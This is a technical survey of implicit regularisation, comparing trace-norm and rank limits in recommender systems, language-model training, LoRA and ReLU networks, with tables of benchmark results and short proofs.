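A large step size can prevent gradient descent from settling at the rank-1 fit, however small the initialisation. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum if the step size times the largest curvature there exceeds 2. The largest curvature is 27.9 at the rank-1 fit and 11.5 at the flattest fit, so with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the flattest fit but not at the rank-1 fit.

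## Comparisons on ratings data and in language models

Neyshabur and colleagues lean towards low norm because they expect tastes to combine many weak influences. A clean test of that expectation would fit the same ratings with the same loss, once under a rank limit alone and once under a norm limit alone, and tune both equally well. Few published experiments come close. Most compare methods that differ in several ways at once, and how well they are tuned often matters more than the kind of limit.

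### Early tests on film ratings

In 2004, Srebro and colleagues ran a first test of norm-based methods on the ratings that the 100 most active MovieLens users gave to the 100 most-rated films. The baselines were a low-rank fit by squared error and K-medians, which sorts users into K groups and predicts each group's median rating. The norm-based methods penalised the trace norm or the max-norm and used a hinge loss adapted to star ratings, with four thresholds per user dividing the predictions into five ratings. In the version that worked best, a prediction was penalised at every threshold it fell on the wrong side of, or too close to, so larger mistakes were penalised more.

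The ratings were split at random into four parts, and each part was used in turn for testing. The best baseline and the best norm-based method were chosen by cross-validation on the other three parts, separately for each measure of error.

| Test part | Share of wrong ratings, baseline | Share of wrong ratings, norm-based | Mean absolute error, baseline | Mean absolute error, norm-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
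| 1 | 0.575 | 0.562 | 0.691 | 0.677 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.527 | 0.681 | 0.646 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.550 | 0.696 | 0.686 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 0.673 |

The norm-based methods did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and the max-norm was selected in seven of the eight. But the table has only 10,000 cells, so the average difference of 0.010 in the share of wrong ratings amounts to at most 100 ratings. Each test part has at most 2,500 ratings, so an error rate near 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the average difference. About 60% of the advantage in mean absolute error comes from test part 3.

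The test is also weak evidence on whether constraining rank or norm works better. The low-rank fit minimised squared error, while the selected norm-based methods all used a loss designed for mean absolute error, so some of the gain may come from the loss. On mean absolute error, the strongest baseline was always K-medians with two groups, so sorting users into two groups had already beaten the low-rank fit. The most active users and most popular films also form the densest part of the data, where ratings are easiest to predict.

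Rennie and Srebro removed the limit on size in 2005 by running gradient descent on the factors, with 100 columns in each. They used the full MovieLens set of a million ratings and EachMovie, with 2.8 million ratings by about 37,000 users. Their competitors were nine methods that Benjamin Marlin had tested on the same data, of which two probabilistic models, URP and Attitude, had done best. The measure is mean absolute error divided by the error of random guessing:

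| Method | MovieLens, known users | MovieLens, new users | EachMovie, known users | EachMovie, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URP | 0.434 | 0.444 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Attitude | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.452 | 0.455 |
| Trace norm | 0.416 | 0.420 | 0.440 | 0.434 |

The trace norm performed best in all four columns, though only by a very small margin for known users on EachMovie. For known users on MovieLens, the gain was about 0.026 stars. These results are much stronger evidence than the 2004 test for the claim that a norm-limited factorisation predicts well. They still do not compare a norm limit with a rank limit, because the two strongest competitors were models of a different kind.

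### Netflix and the weighted penalty

The Netflix Prize produced a far larger comparison. Netflix offered the prize to the first team to reduce the root-mean-square error of its own recommender, 0.9514, by 10%. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, collected the results that teams reported for plain matrix factorisation. One of the earliest methods filled in the missing ratings, applied a standard singular value decomposition, and reached an error of about 0.94. Simon Funk ignored the missing ratings, trained the factors by gradient descent with a squared penalty, and reached 0.93. On another, slightly easier set of withheld ratings, later teams' errors ranged from 0.9094 to 0.8985 with essentially the same model. Set-up alone accounted for this spread of 0.011, in a contest where a difference of 0.01 was considered large.

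The teams' set-ups included a choice between the plain and the weighted trace norm, although most teams did not describe it that way. Stochastic gradient descent visits one rating at a time and usually shrinks that rating's user and item rows at each visit, so it shrinks the row of a user with 1,000 ratings a hundred times as often as the row of a user with ten. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* that this amounts to penalising each row in proportion to its number of ratings, which gives the weighted trace norm with the sample frequencies as weights. Basic alternating least squares penalises all rows equally, which gives the plain trace norm, and it predicts ratings much less well. The 0.8985 result came from a version of alternating least squares that weights the penalty on each row by its number of ratings.

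Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2010) compared the two norms directly on Netflix's ratings and found that the weighted trace norm lowered the root-mean-square error by roughly 0.01 relative to the unweighted one. All the other differences between teams changed the error by about as much.

### Does a larger inner dimension keep helping?

Most recommenders called low-rank also put a squared penalty on the factors, so they limit both rank and norm. Raising the rank limit k and retuning the penalty each time shows which limit matters. Accuracy should peak at some small k and then fall if the rank limit supplies the useful bias, but rise and level off if the penalty does.

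Rendle, Zhang and Koren varied the rank k from 16 to 512 on the ten million ratings of MovieLens 10M. They tried four penalties and two learning rates at k = 64 and used the best pair for every k. The error fell as k grew, but only from 0.7756 at k = 64 to 0.7720 at k = 512. Averaging over many sampled pairs of factors, instead of fitting a single pair, reduced the error more, to 0.7633 at k = 512. An average of many rank-512 matrices can have a much higher rank, so the rank limit does not apply to that prediction. Both effects are small compared with the effect of careful set-up. Earlier papers had reported errors of 0.803 and 0.8256 for essentially the same model that scored 0.7720.

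The 2021 study used much larger values of k to predict which items a person will choose, from records of past choices without ratings. The model fits a 1 to every recorded choice and pulls all predictions weakly towards 0, with a penalty that grows with the number of choices. The best k was 2,048 on MovieLens 20M, where people had 73 recorded choices on average, and 8,192 on the Million Song Dataset, which records what people listened to. The factors for the Million Song Dataset contain five billion numbers, about 150 for every recorded choice, but the penalty still prevents overfitting.

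Accuracy levelled off at around k = 1,000 on the films and k = 8,000 on the songs. Rendle and colleagues tuned the penalty at the largest k and reused it at the others, so the curves exaggerate how much accuracy small models lose. Even so, k = 64 on the films and k = 256 on the songs beat the results that others had reported for the same method. They also found that, as k grew, accuracy stopped improving when the penalty weighted all rows equally but kept rising when it weighted them by frequency.

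*Discrete-event Tensor Factorization* (2025) reports results at k = 256 on Netflix data and on purchases from the clothing retailer H&M. Every factorisation model improved in a few runs at k = 512 and 1,024, which were done without a full new hyperparameter search.

Sweeps have given different results. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) fitted MovieLens 32M by alternating least squares and found the best results at k = 10 with a strong penalty. Larger models fitted the training ratings more closely but predicted worse. A useful rank limit would produce this pattern, but so would a penalty that is too weak for the larger models or that weights all rows equally. The 2021 results on very similar data make the penalty explanation more likely, though they don't prove it.

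He, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Embedding Scaling in Collaborative Filtering*, varied k on ten data sets with four models. On the ModCloth clothing data, accuracy rose steadily for all four models, and one was still improving at k = 16,384. On MovieLens 100K, plain factorisation rose, fell, rose slightly and fell again. They attribute the declines to accidental clicks and other noisy records, which a large model can memorise. The decline shrank when they dropped the training examples with the highest loss, which supports this explanation.

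Noise may well matter, but rank cannot explain the last decline. MovieLens 100K has 943 users, so the factors can produce every possible table once k reaches 943. Any change in accuracy beyond that point must come from the training, for example from the starting values or from a penalty that no longer suits the size of the factors.

Together, the sweeps suggest using the norm as the main control on capacity. With a well-chosen penalty, k mostly affects memory and time, and raising it brings steadily smaller gains. On the song data, raising k from 1,024 to 8,192 increased the time for one pass over the data from 90 seconds to 40 minutes.

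### Which norm, and on what

A norm limit is not automatically a good one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models*, sorted linear recommenders into those that amount to a trace-norm penalty and those that penalise the squared entries of an item-by-item weight matrix W. The second kind predicts a person's choices as a weighted sum of their past choices, and W holds the weights. The trace-norm group did worse on all three of their data sets. Two of these are the ones that the 2021 study used, with the same test procedure, so its result can stand beside theirs. The scores are nDCG@100, which rewards a ranking for placing the withheld items near the top, with 1 as the maximum:

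| Method | MovieLens 20M | Million Song |
|---|---|---|
| Trace norm, all cells and rows weighted equally | 0.392 | 0.279 |
| Squared trace norm, through dropout | 0.393 | 0.328 |
| Weighted factorisation, older run | 0.386 | 0.257 |
| Weighted factorisation, retuned in 2021 | 0.425 | 0.368 |
| Squared penalty on W, full rank | 0.424 | 0.392 |
| Squared penalty on W, then cut to low rank | 0.424 | 0.384 |

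Their explanation is that a trace-norm penalty on a fully known table of 1s and 0s is too rigid, because the only number to tune is the amount it subtracts from every singular value. Dropout, which switches off random columns of the factors during training, adds the square of the trace norm as a penalty. It leads to the same kind of solution, with a different rule for the amount subtracted.

By that argument, the first two rows should have nearly equal scores after tuning. They do on the films, but they differ by 0.049 on the songs. The penalties cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the search for settings or the cap on k. The difference is larger than the 0.024 gap between the retuned factorisation and the best method on the songs.

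The retuned factorisation also weakens the case against trace-norm penalties as a class. It too has a squared penalty on the factors, but it gives empty cells a low weight and penalises rows according to their frequency. With those changes it matches the best method on the film data. It still trails the full-rank model on the song data, which Rendle and colleagues suggest may have a very high rank.

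For the item-by-item models, Li, Liu and colleagues varied the rank from about 1,000 to 10,000. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, at a different rank for each data set. Lowering the rank therefore reduces accuracy only a little if the rank stays in the thousands, and it saves a lot of memory. For the songs, the full W has 1.7 billion entries, while two factors with 1,000 columns each have 82 million in total.

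### A trace-norm penalty in language models

Andriianov and colleagues used the trace norm in place of standard weight decay to train language models of 124, 257 and 500 million parameters on 2.5, 5.1 and 10 billion tokens of text, respectively. The penalty did not improve the models' text prediction, and halving the effective rank of the middle-sized model raised its validation loss by about 1%. At about the same effective rank, the exact penalty gave a higher final loss than an approximation that takes less compute.

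The penalty's benefit is compression after training, when each weight matrix can be split into two thin factors. The 500-million-parameter model has matrices of 1,280 by 3,584, so factoring one saves parameters only if the rank is below 943, and a rank of about 500 nearly halves its size. Cutting each matrix to its effective rank preserved the model's quality, but cutting further degraded it sharply.

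With a validation loss up to 4% above that of the best uncompressed model, the 500-million-parameter model shrank by a factor of 1.89 after trace-norm training and 1.14 after standard weight decay. The speedups were smaller, 1.18 and 1.01 respectively, because two small multiplications have more overhead than one large one. The factored models were faster than the uncompressed ones only for large batches of text.

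In the 124-million-parameter model, compression by a factor of 1.42 raised the loss from 3.113 to 3.133 and hardly changed the scores on three tests of common sense and school science. A model this small scores poorly on these tests even without compression, so they are not a sensitive check.

One comparison sets a trace-norm penalty against Cuttlefish, an earlier method that limits rank. Cuttlefish trains full matrices until their ranks settle, then splits each into factors of that rank and continues training. In four matched settings with a 124-million-parameter model, the trace-norm penalty gave a much lower effective rank than Cuttlefish at a similar loss. But Cuttlefish saves memory during training once it has split the matrices, whereas the trace-norm method keeps full matrices until the end and saves memory only afterwards.

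The advantage also depends on the optimiser. As the rank fell, the loss rose slowly with Adam and Lion but steeply with Muon, which by itself produced higher effective ranks than most of the other optimisers.

### Accuracy when labels are wrong

The trace-norm penalty improved accuracy when many training labels were wrong. Andriianov and colleagues trained a network of 15 million parameters on 3,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing some labels at random. With 60% of the labels replaced, the network trained with the penalty classified 63.6% of clean test images correctly, compared with 45.8% under standard weight decay. With 10% replaced, accuracy was 88.0% with the penalty, 86.9% with standard weight decay and 88.0% with no decay. The benefit therefore comes from preventing the network from memorising wrong labels, and it nearly vanishes when few labels are wrong.

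They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model for classifying text, on four data sets, penalising the trace norm of the change from the pretrained weights. This beat a squared penalty on the same change at every noise level, by 0.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

Two features of the experimental design favour the method somewhat. Training ran for a fixed time, so the networks had time to memorise, and stopping early might have helped the competing methods. The strength of the penalty was also chosen using data with clean labels, which someone with unreliable labels may not have.

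### Fixing the rank in advance

LoRA directly limits the rank of the change to a pretrained matrix. The adapted matrix is W₀ + UVᵀ, where W₀ is the frozen pretrained matrix and UVᵀ has rank at most k, which the user chooses before training. Balzano and colleagues note that the sum generally still has full rank. In the networks they show, training changed a small share of a late layer's singular values and left the others almost unchanged, which suggests why a small k can be enough.

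The main advantage of low-rank factors is that they save memory. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while factors with k = 16 hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The optimiser needs to store running averages only for the factors. A trace-norm penalty on the change, as in the BERT experiment, also constrains the change without fixing its rank, but it requires keeping the full-size change in memory throughout training.

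Lowering the rank of a whole weight matrix after pretraining is much harder than keeping the fine-tuning update low-rank. When Andriianov and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 124-million-parameter model with the trace-norm penalty, 1,000 steps lowered its effective rank by 15.9% and raised its loss by 2.5%. Applying the penalty from the start of pretraining gave a much lower loss at the same rank. Developers can also limit rank from the start, as DeepSeek did by factoring the query matrices in DeepSeek-V3's attention layers, which reduced the number of parameters.

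The practical case for limiting rank when adapting a model rests on memory use, which can be calculated exactly in advance. The BERT experiment compared the rank limit only with a squared penalty and with no penalty, so it did not test how its accuracy compares with that of a norm penalty on the same change.

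## From matrix factorisation to neural networks

In 2014 Neyshabur and colleagues used the equivalence between matrix factorisation and linear networks with one hidden layer to suggest why networks with far more weights than training examples can still predict well. They argued that the number of hidden units does not control a network's capacity, and that in the linear case limiting the norm of the factors is a better inductive bias than limiting their rank. Nonlinear networks may likewise predict well because training finds small weights. The ideal model would then have infinitely many hidden units and a limit on the total size of its weights.

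### Wider networks and test error

They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), with each image shrunk to 100 pixels. They used stochastic gradient descent without weight decay or other explicit regularisation, and continued until the training error was zero.

A network with 32 hidden units and 3,520 weights was enough to classify all 50,000 training digits correctly. The test error kept falling as more units were added, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which happens from 455 units. If width controlled capacity, the test error should have risen beyond 32 units, since the fit could not improve and the set of candidate networks kept growing.

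Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks generalise better only because the true labels are too complicated for narrower ones to describe well. They trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for the digits and 16 for the photographs, and changed every label that disagreed with its predictions. A network of that size could then fit the data perfectly, so extra width could not improve the description. In runs on 2,000 training images, the test error still kept falling as width increased beyond the point where the training error reached zero. They then replaced 5% of the labels at random, which gave wide networks noise to memorise, and saw no significant overfitting. Adding weight decay improved the test error slightly and left the pattern unchanged.

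Making a network wider can increase its test error at some sizes. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a later finding called double descent, in which the test error falls as the network grows, rises as it approaches the size that just fits the training data, and then falls again. The second fall agrees with the 2014 result.

These experiments are good evidence that something other than width limits capacity, but much weaker evidence that a norm does, because Neyshabur and colleagues did not measure any norm of the trained networks. They wrote that they did not know which notion of complexity training was keeping small.

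### When a small network fits the data

Neyshabur and colleagues argued on computational grounds that the existence of a small network that describes the data does not explain learning. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, when the inputs are lists of D signs and a network with about log D hidden units labels every input correctly, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/4 even half of the time.

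The proof uses pairs of hidden units, one with input w·x and the other with input w·x − 1. When w·x is an integer, their outputs differ by 1 if w·x is positive and by 0 otherwise, so a small network can count how many of several such conditions an input meets. Learning to tell whether an input meets all of them is hard under cryptographic assumptions.

Fitting a small network is also hard. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU is NP-hard, even approximately. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer, even with two-dimensional inputs. Both results assume only P ≠ NP, but a learner can get around them by training a larger network. The 2014 theorem rules this out because it covers every kind of predictor, but it therefore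 needs stronger assumptions, namely that certain problems are hard on randomly drawn instances. These assumptions might fail even if P ≠ NP.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not settle the matter, because the learning theorem assumes only that there is no polynomial-time algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables n. This breaks any lower bound that assumed the hypothesis, but such a running time can still be far above every polynomial. The refutation also has no practical effect for now. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm for the same problem is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

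The theorem is still, as it was in 2014, a conditional result about worst-case data. Photographs and digits are evidently not worst-case, and Neyshabur and colleagues asked which property makes them learnable. They suggested it was that a network with small weights can fit them.

### Does training look for small norms?

Norms were a candidate for the quantity that training keeps low because, in the linear case, limiting the norm gives guarantees on prediction error and a tractable problem. But this explanation requires training to favour small norms without an explicit constraint, and on Razin and Cohen's 2 by 2 table gradient descent sends every norm to infinity. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, Razin (2024) proposes rank instead. He extends the idea to tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions, because factorising a tensor is equivalent to training certain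 convolutional networks with polynomial nonlinearities. He also finds that predictors of extremely low tensor rank can fit standard image data sets.

For ordinary ReLU networks trained on squared error, neither the low-norm nor the low-rank account clearly holds. Vardi reports that even for a single ReLU, any function of the weights that gradient flow always minimises must take the same value at all nonzero weights, which makes it uninformative. Training still roughly minimises the Euclidean norm in this case, since it reaches weights at most twice as long as the shortest ones that fit the data. In two-layer ReLU networks with small data sets, gradient flow on squared error does not generally tend towards low-rank weight matrices.

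Classification is different, and the 2014 experiments were about classification. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that classifies every example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow for ever and only their direction settles. For ReLU networks without bias terms or skip connections, that direction satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

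minimise the sum of all squared weights, such that the correct class leads by at least 1 on every training example

The theorem gives the norm a role without any explicit penalty. However, it guarantees only first-order conditions, which a point can satisfy without being even a local minimum. Convergence can also be very slow. For a linear predictor, the distance to the limit generally shrinks only as 1/log T after T steps. The theorem also does not exactly cover the 2014 runs, because Neyshabur and colleagues modified the loss to reach zero once the correct class's score leads by 13, so training stops at finite weights.

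### Weight decay on a ReLU network

If small weights are the bias, we need to know which functions have small weights. For matrices the answer was the trace norm. Neyshabur and colleagues worked out the corresponding answer for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output,

f(x) = v₁[u₁·x]₊ + v₂[u₂·x]₊ + … + v_k[u_k·x]₊

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, u_j holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, and v_j is its outgoing weight. They proved that the following two ways of training are equivalent:

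- Add (λ/2) Σ (|u_j|² + v_j²) to the loss, which is weight decay.
- Add λ Σ |v_j| to the loss and require every u_j to have length at most 1.

The proof is the scalar identity from the trace norm, applied to each hidden unit:

1. For any c > 0, [cu·x]₊ = c[u·x]₊. Multiplying u_j by c and dividing v_j by c therefore leaves f unchanged.
2. By step 1 we can always make u_j and v_j equal in size, so by the scalar identity the least penalty for unit j is λ|u_j||v_j|.
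3. This product does not change under rescaling, so we can rescale again until |u_j| = 1, and the penalty becomes λ|v_j|. A shorter u_j would need a larger v_j for the same output, so allowing lengths below 1 changes nothing.

For example, a unit with u = (3, 4) and v = 0.2 has a penalty of ½(25 + 0.04) = 12.52 at λ = 1. Rescaled to u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = 1, it computes the same function with a penalty of 1.

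With several outputs, v_j becomes a vector and |v_j| its length. If we also remove the nonlinearity, the network computes the matrix UVᵀ, which is the sum of the pieces u_jv_jᵀ. The smallest possible Σ|u_j||v_j| over all such factorisations of that matrix is its trace norm, so the ReLU penalty is the trace norm's counterpart. The two differ greatly because ReLU pieces that point in different directions generally cannot be merged, whereas linear pieces can, and the singular value decomposition gives a set of linear pieces with the smallest total penalty. For example, in one dimension a linear network can compute f(x) = x with a penalty of 1, but a ReLU network needs [x]₊ − [−x]₊, which has a penalty of 2.

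The theorem leads to a network with infinitely many hidden units, one for each vector u of length at most 1, in which training sets only the outgoing weights. Predictions are linear in these weights and the penalty is the sum of their absolute values, so the problem is convex if the loss is convex. This model is called a convex neural network. With N training examples, it has an optimum with at most N + 1 units, because the predictions on the training data form a point in N dimensions, and any weighted average of points in N dimensions is also a weighted average of at most N + 1 of them. A finite network with weight decay and more than N hidden units is therefore equivalent to the infinite one, and adding more units does not change the best function.

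*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) develops the path-norm, which stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged, and Path-SGD, an optimiser that takes steps suited to this norm. Path-SGD generalised better than stochastic gradient descent on several benchmarks, for both feedforward and recurrent networks, which supports the idea that the choice of norm matters.

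The absolute-value penalty depends on the activation. If a hidden unit outputs (u·x)², multiplying u by c multiplies the output by c², and the split between u and v that minimises weight decay gives a penalty proportional to |v|^(2/3) when u has length 1. This penalty is not convex, and it has the same power as the penalty from weight decay on a product of three matrices. *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* (2021) proves that training such a network with weight decay is NP-hard in the limit of weak decay. Penalising the cubes of the weights instead restores the absolute value and leads to a convex program that finds the global optimum.

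### A convex problem that is still hard

Neyshabur and colleagues hoped that a norm limit might explain why learning is tractable as well as why it generalises. The convex form of the ReLU problem does not explain tractability, because it has infinitely many unknowns, one for every possible hidden unit.

For a factorised matrix, we could compute the largest singular value of the gradient to test whether a solution was optimal and, if it was not, to find the best column to add. For a ReLU network, the same test requires finding the hidden unit that would lower the loss fastest. Let g_i be the rate at which the loss would fall if the prediction for example x_i rose. The best unit is given by the vector u of length 1 that maximises |Σ g_i[u·x_i]₊|.

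Without the ReLU, the sum is u·(Σ g_i x_i), and the best u points along that vector. With the ReLU, each u switches some examples on and others off. For example, two opposite inputs with equal pulls cancel in the linear case, but a ReLU can respond to just one of them. If all the pulls are positive, the best value is the length of the longest vector Σ g_i x_i over all 2^N subsets of the N examples.

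Wang and Pilanci (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, connect this search to Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a ReLU network that classifies every example with margin at least 1 and has a penalty within about 0.6% of the smallest possible. This holds even when every example has the same label.

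They also identify data for which the problem is easy. If inputs with the same label never form an obtuse angle, and inputs with different labels never form an acute one, two hidden units are enough, one for each label, and a small convex program finds them. If only the condition on different labels holds, a polynomial-time algorithm comes within about 25% of the optimum.

In the linear case, the norm limit makes the problem tractable for any convex loss and any data, but for ReLU networks tractability also depends on the data. Deeper networks are further from the matrix case, since the set of functions with a bounded weight-decay penalty can be non-convex, as Ongie and Parhi showed.

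### Low rank from weight decay in deep networks

When many matrices are multiplied together, weight decay on each of them favours a product of low rank. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, look for a similar effect in the individual weight matrices of nonlinear networks. They measure it by the ratio of a matrix's spectral norm to its Frobenius norm, which is 1 for a matrix of rank 1 and 1/√r for a matrix whose r nonzero singular values are equal.

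Consider a classifier with K weight matrices, one output, logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1, in which scaling any one matrix scales the output by the same factor. At a stationary point of training with weight decay of strength λ, the loss gradient for each matrix balances the decay. Every layer therefore has the same squared Frobenius norm, and λ times that squared norm is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. If the spectral norms were tiny compared with the Frobenius norms, the outputs would be too small for the loss gradient to balance the decay. A simple version of this argument shows that, unless the weights are all zero, the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm, averaged over the layers, is at least √λ × e^(1/2 − 1/K).

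This guarantee is weak at realistic settings. The last layer is a single row, so its ratio is always 1 and the average over K layers is always at least 1/K. With three layers, the bound exceeds 1/3 only when λ is above about 0.08, which is very strong decay.

In their experiments, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on 1,000 random inputs, labelled by a rapidly oscillating function. As they strengthened the weight decay, the average ratio rose, even when the networks misclassified many examples. Low rank in these networks therefore doesn't show that they have learned the structure in the data. In another experiment, they trained two networks with weight decay on tasks with perpendicular inputs, then added the networks' weights. The combined network performed nearly as well as the separate networks on both tasks, unless the decay was too weak.

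They also found that the inverse ratio, which they call the stable rank, was far below the matrices' dimensions in pretrained language models of up to six billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the inverse ratio of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can never exceed 64 and is about 32 for a matrix of random Gaussian numbers. A comparison with the same models trained without decay would be better evidence.

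### Bounds that count only large singular values

Low rank in a network's weight matrices matters for prediction only if it reduces capacity. Ledent and colleagues prove bounds that tighten as the rank falls. In their bounds, a network with L weight matrices, all of size W by W and rank r, needs a number of training examples that grows as WrL², compared with W²L² for a bound that counts every weight. With W = 1,000, L = 10 and r = 20, that is 2 million instead of 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

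Trained matrices are only approximately low-rank, so the proof splits each one at a threshold τ:

1. If the sum of σ^p over the singular values is at most S, then at most S/τ^p of them exceed τ. For p = 1, S = 100 and τ = 5, that is at most 20.
2. The part of the matrix with singular values above τ has low rank, and the proof bounds its capacity by counting parameters.
3. The rest has a small Frobenius norm, and a norm-based argument bounds its capacity.
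4. The threshold that balances the two parts gives the final bound.

The value of p can differ from layer to layer, and one can choose it after training. Norm-based bounds for deep networks usually contain the product of all the layers' spectral norms, which is 1,024 for ten layers of spectral norm 2. Here the number of examples scales with that product raised to the power 2p/(p + 2), which gives a factor of 1,024 at p = 2, 16 at p = ½ and 1 at p = 0. However, a smaller p increases the contribution of the many small singular values.

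These bounds still depend on width even at p = 2, so they do not describe the infinitely wide network of 2014. They are consistent with an intermediate position, in which a network's capacity depends on both the number and the size of the strong directions in each layer. They also do not explain why training would produce such layers.

### Low rank at the expense of the margin

In deep networks, small weights do not always come with good predictions. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) study classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. In their model the last layers are linear and the features entering them can take any values, so the matrix of class scores is a product of matrices. Gradient flow converges to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights at margin 1, where the margin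 here is the lead of the correct class over every other class.

Trained classifiers usually show neural collapse: the features of each class gather around their average, and the class averages are equally far apart. With ten classes, the score table then has rank 9. This arrangement has the largest possible margin for a given Frobenius norm of the score table. But training penalises the size of the factors, and a product of many matrices can reach a given norm with smaller factors when it has few nonzero singular values. If every matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and r equal nonzero singular values, each singular value is 1/√r, and every further multiplication divides the product's norm by √r.

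We can compute the margins for three arrangements of ten classes. The score table has Frobenius norm 1 in the second column, and every matrix in the product has Frobenius norm 1 in the others.

| Arrangement of the classes | Score table fixed | 2 matrices | 3 matrices | 6 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse, rank 9 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.0014 |
| Five opposite pairs, rank 5 | 0.224 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.0040 |
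| Evenly spaced on a circle, rank 2 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.0048 |

With two matrices, where the penalty is the trace norm, neural collapse is best. With three, the opposite pairs are better, and with six, the circle is best, although neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart. Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse is not optimal with three matrices and at least six classes, or with four or more matrices and at least four classes. They also prove that, as the number of matrices goes to infinity, the circle is the best arrangement within a natural class of symmetric ones.

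Neural collapse remains a local optimum at every depth, so gradient flow can converge either to it or to a low-rank solution, depending on the initialisation. Small initial weights favour low rank, as in deep matrix factorisation. Large width makes low rank less likely, because a wide random network initially pushes all the class directions almost equally.

Garrod and colleagues also tested real networks by attaching ReLU layers to a ResNet-20 image classifier and training it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding layers lowered the effective rank of the average class scores, more strongly on MNIST, while widening the layers generally raised it. Across 45 MNIST models, those with lower effective rank tended to perform worse on test data, though some high-rank models also did badly.

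Minimising the sum of squared weights still meaningfully describes what training favours in these networks, as Neyshabur and colleagues suggested. But in deeper networks this becomes a preference for low rank, and a low-rank solution can reach a small training loss by making its scores large, even if it separates the classes poorly.
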